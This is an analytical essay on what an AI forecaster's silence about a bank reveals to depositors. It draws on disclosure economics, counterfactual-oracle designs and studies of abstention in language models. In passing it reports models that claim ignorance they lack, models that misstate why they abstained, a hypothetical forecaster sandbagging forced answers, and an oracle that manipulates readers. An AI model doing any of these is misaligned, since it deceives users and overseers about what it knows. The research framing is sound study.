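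A flat cost can also fail to stop unraveling if very bad outcomes are common enough. A bank at the threshold gains from publishing by the gap between its score and the average of the scores below it. With evenly spread scores, this gap shrinks to nothing near the bottom of the scale, so even a small cost eventually outweighs it. Bertomeu and colleagues contrast this with the Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal bell curve. With density ½e^(−|*x*|), the gap never falls below 1. If publishing costs 0.9, a bank at any threshold is therefore better off publishing, so no threshold can last.

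As the cost rises past 1, the predictor goes abruptly from being unable to sustain any partial silence to withholding more than half of its answers. A soundness score that stops at 0 cannot have such a tail, but a forecast of a bank's losses might.

Full disclosure is also possible if each predictor that cannot afford to publish reveals its score by publicly spending an equal amount. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that predictors would settle on this, since those that did the spending would end up with nothing.

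When firms decide repeatedly whether to disclose, uncertain costs can encourage them to do so. *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) finds that thinking about the future makes low-cost firms disclose more and high-cost firms disclose less. If costs vary widely but are low on average, firms disclose everything.

### Estimates from companies' forecasts

Bertomeu and colleagues estimate their model from 19,060 yearly observations of companies, some with a published earnings forecast and some without. They measure earnings relative to analysts' consensus, in standard deviations of actual earnings. In these units, the cost of publishing has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 4.04. Managers' private expectations vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

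If the cost were always 1.77, almost no manager would publish, because news that good is rare. Yet managers publish about a third of the time even when earnings turn out to match the consensus, because costs vary. On the estimated curve, about a third of costs are below zero, meaning the manager gains from publishing for some reason other than a higher share price. The variation in costs also explains the many published forecasts of bad news, which a fixed threshold would rule out. Silence lowers investors' estimate by only 0.11, since it usually reflects the manager's costs more than the news.

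These costs are inferred from managers' behavior, so they include anything that keeps a manager quiet, even ignorance. The estimates also assume that the cost is unrelated to the news. If the two are related, more than one set of values fits the data, although the data rule out a strong tendency for worse news to be costlier to publish.

Cheynel and Liu-Watts use a narrower definition. In the fixed-cost model, the lowest published value exceeds the value of silence by exactly *c* (20 against 10 in the bank example), whereas the two are equal in a model with only possible ignorance. Their estimator uses the lowest disclosure, the average disclosure and how often firms disclose, and it gives a cost of zero if ignorance is the only reason for silence. They find positive costs for about two in ten firms that made at least one forecast, so by this measure most firms' silence can be explained without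 a cost. Among the firms with positive costs, the median cost is about 2% of the firm's assets.

### What publishing could cost an AI forecaster

The most obvious risk of publishing an AI's forecast about a bank is harm to the bank. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017) provides evidence that publication can affect deposits. It examines partial lists of banks that had secretly taken emergency loans during the Great Depression. After the lists unexpectedly became public, depositors withdrew more money from the banks on them than from banks left off. In the model, the score already accounts for depositors' lower opinion of a weak bank, so *c* should include only further harm, such as a run that starts because every depositor sees the same number at once.

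A newspaper might also pay an auditor to recompute each score before printing it, and the fee would be about the same for a strong bank as for a weak one. Liability depends more on the score, because a bank may sue over a forecast that it will fail but has little reason to sue over a good score.

Harm and liability tend to grow as the news worsens. With evenly spread scores, the threshold for publishing is twice the cost of publishing a score at the threshold, and the cost of publishing any other score doesn't affect it. Suppose the cost is 10 for the worst bank and falls steadily to 0 for the best. The threshold is then 16.7 and the average hidden score is 8.3, compared with 20 and 10 under a flat cost of 10. The forecaster hides the worst scores in both cases but publishes those between 16.7 and 20 only under the falling cost, so silence implies a lower score there.

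This depends on the level of the cost as well as its slope. If the cost fell steadily from 20 for the worst bank to 0 for the best, silence would be worth 14.3, which is better news than under the flat cost of 10. A sloping cost makes silence worse news only if publishing a score of 20 costs less than 10.

The contrast is sharpest for the yes-or-no question of whether a bank will fail. If 2% of banks fail, a flat cost of 5 for publishing any forecast can keep the forecaster silent about every bank, and depositors remain 98% confident that each one will survive. If the cost applies only to "will fail", the forecaster publishes every "will survive", so a bank with no published forecast is certain to fail.

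Publishing good news can provoke a rival to attack. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) combines a flat cost of publishing with a rival that attacks a firm if it believes the firm is valuable enough. Suppose publishing costs 10 points, and a rival attacks any bank it believes scores at least 70, which costs the bank 45 points. In one equilibrium, the forecaster publishes only scores between about 58 and 70. Silence then covers both the weakest and the strongest banks and is worth 48, so it is hardly bad news. Suijs also finds equilibria in which a firm publishes its bad news to show the rival that it isn't worth attacking.

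Liability can have the opposite effect if depositors can sue a newspaper for hiding what its forecaster knew. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of lawsuits over concealed bad news reduces disclosure of good news. Suppose this risk makes the newspaper publish every score below 50, while publishing still costs 10. The newspaper then withholds only scores between 50 and 70, so a depositor who finds no score for her bank should raise her estimate from 50 to 60.

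## What an AI forecaster's abstention reveals under a fixed rule

An AI forecaster may abstain only because its developers trained it to or because its operator told it not to publish certain forecasts. It may have no aim like that of a manager who withholds bad news to keep a share price up.

Many such rules depend on confidence. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes a classic one, Chow's rule, under which a system gives its most probable answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the chance that a language model abstains on a multiple-choice question as a smooth function of its confidence and the question's difficulty. At one level of confidence, the language model is as likely to abstain as to answer. A forecaster can follow either kind of rule without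 considering what depositors think of a bank.

A depositor can still learn from the forecaster's silence. What she learns depends on how often the forecaster is silent about failing banks compared with sound ones, whatever the reason.

### The odds formula

Suppose the forecaster lacks an answer with probability *p* and then always abstains. When it has an answer, it withholds "will fail" at rate *w* and "will survive" at rate *h*. It is therefore silent about a failing bank with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and about a sound bank with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of survival) by the ratio of the two:

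odds after silence = odds before × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

If *w* = *h*, the ratio is 1 and the depositor learns nothing from silence. If a newspaper bars its forecaster from all questions about banks, *w* = *h* = 1. If it instead loses a tenth of its forecasts to server faults, regardless of their content, *w* = *h* = 0.1.

If *h* is larger than *w*, silence is evidence against failure. A service that publishes only warnings has *w* = 0 and *h* = 1, so its silence multiplies the odds of failure by *p*. People rely on this when they go sailing because they have heard no storm warning.

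Now suppose that 5% of banks fail, so the odds of failure are 1 to 19, and that the newspaper's rule is to publish every "will survive" and no "will fail". Then *w* = 1, *h* = 0 and the ratio is 1/*p*. A forecaster that wanted depositors to think well of every bank would withhold the same answers, so the depositor's estimate is the same whether or not the forecaster has that motive.

| Chance of ignorance (*p*) | Silence rate (*s*) | Odds of failure multiplied by | Chance of failure after silence | Chance that a silent forecaster is ignorant |
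|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10 | 34.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 100 | 84% | 17% |

At *p* = 10%, 69% of silences come from ignorance. The other 31% all concern banks that will fail, so the chance of failure given silence is still seven times the base rate.

The motive matters in two other ways. A depositor who knows the forecaster's motive can work out *w* and *h*, but with a fixed rule someone has to tell her, or she has to infer them from past forecasts. A fixed rule also does not change when beliefs change. A newspaper with a rule against publishing soundness scores below 33.3 will go on hiding a score of 30 even when depositors have come to assume that an unpublished score is even lower.

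### The base rate over the silence rate

The chance of failure after a silence has a shortcut. Out of 1,000 banks, 50 will fail. At *p* = 10%, the forecaster is silent about all 50, because it either doesn't know or isn't allowed to say, and about 95 of the 950 sound banks. So 50 of the 145 silent banks will fail, or 34.5%. In general, when the forecaster never publishes "will fail",

chance of failure after silence = *b*/*s*,

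where *b* is the base rate of failure and *s* is the silence rate, here *b* + (1 − *b*)*p*. The depositor doesn't need to know *p*. She needs to know how often banks fail and how often the forecaster abstains, and a later section covers how readers learn the second number.

The shortcut holds whatever share of good answers the forecaster also withholds, since withholding them only increases *s*. If the forecaster publishes some "will fail" forecasts, *b*/*s* becomes an upper limit, because the banks it abstains on cannot include more failing banks than there are in total. With *w* = 0.5 and *p* = 10%, the limit is 41% and the true figure is 22%. A reader who knows nothing about the rule can still use the limit. If 5% of banks fail and a forecaster abstains on half of all banks, the chance of failure among those it abstains on cannot exceed 10%.

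Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they put the chance of failure at 30% or more. Silence alone then starts a run if *b*/*s* is at least 30%, which means a silence rate of 16.7% or less and a *p* below about 0.12. For a run threshold *r*, the critical value is

*p* = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *b*)].

If only 2% of banks fail, the critical value drops to about 0.05, so a better-informed forecaster can abstain without causing a run.

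At *p* = 10%, depositors would run on all 145 silent banks, so the newspaper's attempt to protect the 50 weak ones would also endanger 95 sound ones. The 5% base rate includes only the failures that would happen without a run.

Quigley and Walther (2017), in *Inside and outside information*, use a similar run threshold in a model where banks decide what to disclose. They start from a crisis in which investors would run on any bank they knew nothing about, so strong banks disclose, while weak banks stay quiet and face a run. If investors will also see an informative stress test, the strongest banks can rely on it and avoid the cost of disclosing. Their silence makes other silent banks look better, so more banks stay quiet, a process Quigley and Walther call reverse unraveling.

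A newspaper could achieve the first step of this process with a fixed rule. Suppose its forecaster skips banks that have just done well in a stress test, which leaves a fifth of its favorable answers unpublished. At *p* = 1%, the chance that a bank will fail when the forecaster is silent about it is then 20% instead of 84%, and there is no bank run.

### When readers do not know the rule

In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections worldwide. 9to5Google reported that a user who asked Gemini to predict a winner got a stock reply and a suggestion to try Google Search. The reply was the same whoever was ahead, so it contained no information about the race. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had become more willing to answer questions about the American midterms.

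Partial silence caused more trouble the following month. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, answered American users who asked who won the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but sent those who asked about 2020 to the official results. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, quotes users who saw a political motive. Google blamed a "technical gap" in the system that checks election answers against news reports or historical records, and said the same problem affected answers about the 2022 Senate races.

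Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, thinks this may well be true, but points out that Google did not explain why people connecting through Canada or Taiwan got direct answers. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the silence was a glitch or a decision. Because the election result was public, the silence gave no one a reason to change their beliefs about it, though it did change what some people believed about Google.

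A depositor in the same position has to average over the rules she thinks possible. Suppose *p* is 10% and she thinks it equally likely that the forecaster publishes everything it knows or that it hides every failure. Under the first rule it is silent about a failing bank 10% of the time, and under the second it is always silent, which averages to 55%. It is silent about a sound bank 10% of the time under both rules. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 5.5 and raises the probability of failure to 22%, the same as if she knew that the forecaster withheld half of its bad answers.

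An operator can make abstentions uninformative by choosing which questions to answer before anyone looks at the answers. Designers of confidential databases face the same problem, and *Query Auditing*, a set of University of Texas slides, warns that a refusal can reveal sensitive data. Suppose a database has disclosed that three salaries add up to 15, and a user asks for the largest. If the answer is 5, all three salaries must be 5, so answering reveals them. But a system that refuses only in that case reveals them too. The slides propose "simulatable auditing", in which the system uses only the question and the answers it has already released to decide whether to respond. The user has the same information, so she could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. A newspaper could likewise print its list of banks in advance and publish every forecast for the banks on it.

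What the forecaster prints instead of an answer also matters. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests whether readers can detect a secret in a language model's writing. When told to hide the secret, all but one of the models avoided it so strongly that their text resembled it less than unrelated text did. Only 2 of 210 open guesses named the secret, down from 45, but a guesser choosing from a list could often find it by picking the option the text seemed to avoid. A depositor has only two options to choose from, so a forecaster that writes a tactful paragraph about her bank may tell her more than one that prints nothing.

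### When ignorance depends on the answer

The formula also assumes that the forecaster is equally likely to lack an answer for failing and sound banks. This may be false if, for instance, troubled banks file their accounts late. Suppose the forecaster lacks an answer for 40% of failing banks and 10% of sound ones. Even if it publishes everything it knows, its silence multiplies the odds of failure by four, raising the chance from 5% to 17%.

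If the newspaper's rule is to hide every failure, the extra ignorance makes no difference, because the forecaster would have been silent about those banks anyway. Of the 145 banks it is silent about, 50 still fail. Ignorance about troubled banks changes the meaning of silence most when the forecaster is candid. Only a ban on all bank questions keeps silence uninformative no matter which banks the forecaster is ignorant about.

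Confidence rules have this problem too, even though they seem to treat good and bad answers alike. Suppose the forecaster gives 900 of 1,000 banks a 1% chance of failure, 90 banks a 35% chance and 10 banks a 95% chance, and all these estimates are accurate. About 50 banks will fail, as before. If the forecaster answers only when it is at least 90% sure either way, it will be silent about the 90 banks in the middle group. Because most banks are safe, a depositor who knows this will raise their estimate of such a bank's chance of failure from the 5% average to 35% when the forecaster is silent, which is enough for a run.

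A further assumption is that an ignorant forecaster stays silent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large language models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they have too little information, while small ones sometimes abstain when they have enough. Suppose *p* is 50%, but an ignorant forecaster guesses "will survive" four times in five. If the forecaster hides every failure it knows about, it stays silent on 60% of failing banks and 10% of sound ones. The chance of failure after a silence is then 24%, compared with 9.5% if it never guessed. Ignorance therefore makes silence less alarming only when it leads the forecaster to stay silent. Guessing also makes the published forecasts less reliable, since about 2% of the banks forecast to survive now fail.

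### Three reasons to abstain

A forecaster may abstain because it has no answer, because publishing the answer would do harm, or because no forecast would stay true once published. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first two reasons. They use "epistemic abstention" for cases where a model cannot answer reliably, for example because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise, and "safety refusal" for cases where a model declines because answering would be unsafe, even if it could answer.

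If depositors knew that the forecaster was silent because it didn't know the answer, and that it was no more often ignorant about weak banks than about sound ones, they would go back to the base rate of 5%. If they knew that the silence came from a rule against harmful forecasts, their conclusion would depend on what the rule covered. They would still estimate 5% if it covered all bank forecasts, but if it covered only forecasts of failure, they would conclude that the bank was going to fail.

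So a newspaper that honestly labels its silences defeats its own rule. At *p* = 10%, an unlabeled silence means a 34.5% chance of failure. That figure averages the banks the forecaster knows nothing about, which have a 5% chance of failing, and the banks it is protecting, which have a 100% chance. Labels would show which group a bank is in, so the newspaper can protect the weak banks only by printing the same blank for both groups.

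Cases where no forecast would stay true once published are rarer than they may sound. Heitzig cites 1954 proofs, by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome changes gradually as the forecast changes. A sudden upward jump in the outcome doesn't rule out a correct forecast either. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing in calm conditions and an 80% chance in a run, and depositors all run once the published chance of failure reaches 30%. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would both stay true.

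The difficulty arises when people act to prevent what the forecaster predicts. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is 30% or more, and a rescue cuts that chance to 2%. One bank has a 40% chance of failing without a rescue. Its chance stays at 40% if the forecast is below 30% and falls to 2% otherwise, so no published forecast can match the bank's actual chance of failing.

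If the forecaster abstains only in such cases, its silence is a warning that the bank has at least a 30% chance of failing without help. A regulator who understands this may respond by rescuing the bank. The bank's chance of failure is then 2%, but if the forecaster had published that number, the regulator would not have rescued the bank.

Heitzig proposes that the system publish a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole set, on part of it, or on no forecast, and Heitzig proves that such a set always exists. If the regulator does nothing when there is no forecast, the set for this bank is 2% and 40%. A forecaster that may publish sets never has to abstain for lack of a stable answer, though it may still abstain because it doesn't know the answer or is under orders to avoid harm.

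### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

Under another proposal, the AI still reports a single number but answers a different question. In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate people. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses each answer as if nobody would read it.

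Occasionally, and at random, the operator hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is therefore

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by stating the value it expects if its answer stays hidden. It gains nothing from influencing readers, because it earns nothing when it has any.

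Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. Training reduced the error in the hidden forecasts to zero, but not the error in the public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but the training did not push the network toward it.

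Heitzig objects that someone who has read the answer is no longer in a world where nobody reads it, so the forecast describes the wrong world. Rubi and Johannes raise the practical problem that users who get no answer will probably ask again in other words or consult another oracle. The system then scores the hidden forecast in a world where people have read something very like it. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after hiding an answer.

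The design determines what a published forecast means to depositors, but not what a blank page means to them. The oracle's training also depends on how they interpret a blank, because each hidden forecast leaves one where they expected a number. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of failing in calm conditions and a 60% chance in a run. If depositors take the blank for withheld bad news, they run, and over time the scoring system records failures at a rate of 60%. The oracle learns to forecast 60% for a sound bank, which is accurate when nobody reads its forecast. It would forecast 5% only if depositors already knew that the blanks were random.

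Random blanks can make silence less alarming if readers know about them, because they have the same effect as more ignorance. If a forecaster lacks an answer for only 1% of banks and its newspaper hides every forecast of failure, a bank with no published forecast has an 84% chance of failing. If the newspaper also blanked 1% of the remaining forecasts at random, that chance would fall only to 73%. The newspaper would have to blank more than 11% to bring it below the 30% at which depositors run, and the same share of sound banks would lose a forecast that could have reassured their depositors. Armstrong and O'Rourke intend answers to be hidden only with a small probability, so that the oracle stays useful.

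### Readers who disagree about what is bad

Depositors all want their bank to survive, but other audiences are divided. In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) study firms that dislike risk and are unsure what their audience wants. In their example, a firm's cash flow may be steady or erratic. Some investors prefer one and some the other, and the firm does not know which kind it is dealing with. If its cash flow is very steady or very erratic, disclosure could bring either a high price or a low one. A firm in the middle gets a similar price from either kind of investor.

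In equilibrium, the firms in the middle disclose and those at both extremes stay silent. Investors correctly infer that a silent firm is at an extreme but cannot tell which one, so the price they offer reflects an average of the two and depends less on their tastes. This result requires firms to dislike risk as well as be uncertain about their audience. If they did not mind risk, they would care only about the average price they expected, and those with the most to gain would disclose first and start the usual unraveling.

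Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. But a famous school may also stay quiet because applicants already know how good it is, as with Quigley and Walther's strongest banks, so the evidence does not single out Bond and Zeng's explanation. *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2024) finds a similar pattern when the predictor may not know the facts. If the facts matter less to the predictor than to its audience, it discloses moderate news and withholds extreme news.

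An operator could write the same pattern into a fixed rule. Suppose a newspaper publishes soundness scores from 25 to 75 and withholds the rest, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *p* at 10%. After a silence, the depositor's expected score for her bank is still 50, but the chance that it scores below 25 rises from 25% to 45%. The *b*/*s* shortcut gives this figure, because the forecaster is silent on every bank scoring below 25 and on 55% of banks overall.

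A newspaper that wants to avoid angering either side might similarly publish election forecasts only for close races. If the two candidates are equally likely to be far ahead, silence about a race doesn't change the odds on who wins, since *w* = *h* for that question. The silence is still evidence that the race is lopsided, which is useful to a campaign deciding where to send its volunteers.

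## Whether an AI's ignorance can be checked

Silence stays ambiguous only because a forecaster with no answer cannot prove that it has none. Take the 400 banks again, with *p* at 25%. The forecaster has no score for 100 banks and hides the scores of another 100, and depositors estimate all 200 at 33.3. Now suppose an auditor can certify that the forecaster has no score for a bank. Depositors would estimate a certified bank at 50, the average for all banks, so the forecaster gets a certificate for each of the 100 banks it has no score for. Depositors then know that the other silent banks have hidden scores, which average 16.7. The forecaster does better to publish any hidden score above 16.7, which lowers the average of the rest to 8.3, and unraveling continues down to 0.

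For this to work, the auditor has to certify nearly every case of ignorance. If it can certify only 90 of the 100 unknown banks, the other 10 remain in a group with the 300 banks whose scores the forecaster has, and the chance of ignorance in that group is 3.2%. By the square-root rule, the forecaster then hides scores below 15.2, and in 18% of the remaining silences it doesn't know the score.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that a forecaster could in principle prove its ignorance without an auditor by publicly giving up something valuable. Suppose the newspaper gave up the equivalent of 50 points for each bank it knew nothing about. Depositors could believe it, because a forecaster hiding a score of 30 would end up with 0 if it made the same sacrifice and 30 if it published. Every informed forecaster would then publish. But the ignorant forecaster would also end up with 0, down from the 33.3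 it got from ordinary silence, so Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that forecasters would settle on this.

### What "I don't know" is worth as evidence

If a language model said "I don't know" only when it had no answer, readers could take the words as proof that it had none. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They gave each model 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion to mark true or false. Half the conclusions were true. The models got 79% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 60%.

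The researchers then reran the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew the answer to about a third of the problems it had called unknown. By the same calculation, the models knew the answers to 59% of all the problems, and to 82% of those they answered when "Unknown" was available. So choosing "Unknown" is evidence that a model doesn't know the answer, but it is far from proof.

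Ling and colleagues call the excess "abstention inflation". When they replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose the odd word almost as often. A separate classifier judged that in 41% of the abstentions, the model's written reasoning had reached the right answer before the model finally answered "Unknown". The effect came mainly from training models to follow instructions, and it was weaker in larger models.

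When asked whether they had abstained because they could not solve the problem or because it had no answer, the models said it had no answer at least 94.6% of the time, although every one of these problems had one. The question gave them no way to say they could have answered after all, so their replies could not have revealed what the rerun showed. A more charitable reading is that a model that picks "Unknown" may be misjudging the premises rather than admitting ignorance. Both problem sets include other items for which "Unknown" is correct because the premises leave the conclusion open.

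Whether a bank will fail is also a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster that a newspaper allows to answer "cannot say" may do so even for banks it could have judged. If it does this equally often for weak and sound banks, these answers work like random blanks and make each silence a weaker sign of trouble. But it may do this more often for weak banks, because the models chose "Unknown" more often on harder problems and a troubled bank's books may be harder to judge. These unnecessary silences also make it easier for an operator to hide bad forecasts, because readers cannot tell whether the operator ordered an "I don't know" or the model produced it by itself.

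Somebody with direct access to the forecaster could forbid it to abstain and later compare its forced answers with what happened. If 5% of banks fail, a forecaster that knows nothing can be right 95% of the time by always answering "will survive", so the test is whether its forced answers pick out the failing banks better than chance. If they do, the forecaster knew something. If they don't, the test still can't prove ignorance, because the forecaster may have answered badly on purpose to protect the banks. For bank failures, the test also takes a year.

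### How often models admit ignorance

The opposite fault is to answer without knowing. A common test for this is AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025). According to *TIAR* (2026), it draws on 20 datasets and covers six kinds of question a model should decline, such as those with a false premise, missing context or an answer nobody knows. Its best-known finding, which *PhantomBench* (2026) repeats, is that extra training in reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* itself tests models on concepts that do not exist, and finds that how a model handles these is a good guide to how it handles rare, real concepts.

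These tests mostly measure whether a model notices that a question has no answer, rather than whether it notices its own ignorance. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that such categories are the same for every model, when the point is to learn why a particular model cannot answer. Similarly, a depositor's question about the bank has an answer, and she wants to know whether this forecaster knows it.

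Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, come closer to her case because they used only questions that have answers, drawn from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They told 11 leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be 1, 5, 25 or 100 times the reward for a right one, and that "I don't know" would not be penalized. At a penalty of 100, a model should abstain unless it is at least 99% sure. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than an abstention. The models they name, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

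This finding is compatible with abstention inflation, though it looks like the reverse. Ling and colleagues also gave their models four-option questions, including medical ones, with "Unknown" as an added choice, and the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. How readily a model abstains seems to depend heavily on the form of the question, which makes abstention a less reliable sign of what the model knows.

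When a forecaster rarely admits ignorance, silence is a stronger sign of failure, as in the earlier example of a forecaster that guesses. With *p* at 10% and a newspaper that hides every known failure, a bank with no published forecast has a 34.5% chance of failing if the forecaster always admits its ignorance. That chance rises to 83% if the forecaster admits its ignorance only one time in ten and otherwise guesses "will survive".

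Training can change this. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the model's confidence is above

*λ* / (1 + *λ*).

On competition mathematics, raising *λ* from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained on about a third of the problems. On logic puzzles, a model trained with *λ* = 20 stopped answering. Even when this training works well, a model that says "I don't know" may still know something. At *λ* = 10, that answer means only that the model is less than 91% sure, so a forecaster that put a bank's chance of failure at 90% would still give it.

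### Traces inside the model

If a model's words are poor evidence of what it knows, an inspector could look at the computation that produced them. A language model passes a question through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of questions and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a direction, a pattern of changes in the activations that goes with whatever distinguishes the two sets.

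Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, applied this method to several reasons for abstaining, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B, with a check on Llama-3.2-3B. For missing knowledge, they used 64 pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. For refusal, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones. Adding either direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, so the directions influence its behavior rather than just correlating with it.

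They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and refusal was 0.19. For two random directions in a model of this size, it would typically differ from 0 by about 0.02, so the two directions overlap slightly. Lim and colleagues report a similar partial overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, after building a direction for not knowing from three kinds of unanswerable question. They also pushed Llama along each direction on the same trivia question, which it could normally answer. One push made it say that no such person was on record, and the other made it say that it could not provide the information.

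So not knowing and declining to say leave different traces, at least in models of up to 12 billion parameters. It is less clear that the difference would help a depositor. Both teams derived the refusal direction from harmful requests, but a question about a bank is harmless. An inspector would need to recognize when a forecaster is withholding the answer to a harmless question because the answer is bad, and neither team tested that.

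In one experiment, Ling and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer favored the word "Unknown" in versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. The readings were almost the same for problems that the model called unknown but could solve and for problems that it got wrong even without that option, so this signal could not separate hidden knowledge from real ignorance.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, had more success with a related question. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first word, they measured how strongly it favored the most likely opening of an answer over the most likely opening of an admission such as "I don't know". This margin was larger for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one in 81% of pairs on average, with a range from 64% to 91%. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the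 margin favored answering. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to parts of the network's earlier layers that promote an answer and later parts that counteract them too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activations of those parts was 12 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer.

Suppose, optimistically, that an inspector had a signal this good for telling ignorance from concealment. With a cutoff that made both kinds of error equally common, the inspector would sort roughly three cases in four correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 banks, the forecaster is silent about 145, of which 100 are banks it knows nothing about and 45 are failures it is hiding. The inspector would clear 75 of the unknown banks and, by mistake, about 11 of the hidden failures. A cleared bank would then have a 17% chance of failing, and a silent bank that was not cleared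 would have a 60% chance. If depositors withdraw when the chance of failure reaches 30%, this would prevent a run on the cleared banks, but the inspector would have cleared a quarter of the hidden failures.

Depositors cannot carry out such an inspection themselves, because it requires the model's activations and they see only a blank in the newspaper. They would have to rely on an inspector whom the newspaper admits, and they can learn something from whether it admits one. A newspaper that leaves a blank only when its model doesn't know the answer gains from an inspection, so depositors have reason to think worse of a newspaper that refuses.

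### Ignorance by choice

A forecaster that truly has no answer may still have been able to find one. Mohamadi and colleagues gave logic puzzles to a small model trained with *λ* = 1 and asked again whenever it replied "I don't know". The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. An operator decides how many tries a forecaster gets, how long it may work and which documents it may read, so the operator partly decides how often the forecaster has no answer.

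Depositors can sometimes work out whether a forecaster has looked at a bank's score. Suppose publishing is free and the forecaster can secretly learn the score with some effort. If depositors believed that it had not looked, they would assume a score of 50 when it published nothing. The forecaster could then look, publish any score above 50 and withhold the rest. Half the time the score would be above 50, and publishing it would gain the forecaster 25 points on average, so looking would bring an expected gain of 12.5 points. If that gain outweighs the effort of looking, depositors should not believe that the forecaster has not looked.

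Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, study a sender that chooses how much evidence to gather and then whether to pay a third party to certify what it found. The sender would like to promise to learn nothing, because readers' estimates average the same however much it learns, so evidence only costs it money. If readers can watch it gather evidence, it can keep this promise, and they learn nothing. If they can't watch, and evidence and certification are cheap enough, it can't keep the promise because it would gain by looking in secret. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that being able to watch never makes readers better off, and makes them worse off whenever the sender would otherwise have learned something. A rule that made the newspaper reveal how much research it did on each bank could therefore leave readers less informed, because the newspaper could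 then keep a promise to do none.

Their model also complicates the case for certifying ignorance. The sender can have any state of knowledge certified, including none, and when certification is free it always learns nothing and has that certified. In the bank example, a bank certified as unknown is worth 50. If the forecaster looked at every bank instead, unraveling would force it to publish all the scores, which would also average 50, so it would have spent effort for no gain. Free certification would therefore make the forecaster reveal the scores it already had, but remove its reason to find new ones. Readers can do better when certification carries a small fee.

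A forecaster may also learn some things and avoid others. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender that learns in secret, at no cost, and can misreport its findings only within limits. If the sender can prove news that would get it a better outcome than readers' initial beliefs would, readers interpret everything it reports in the way least favorable to it and end up knowing exactly what it knows. The sender can still influence them by choosing what to find out.

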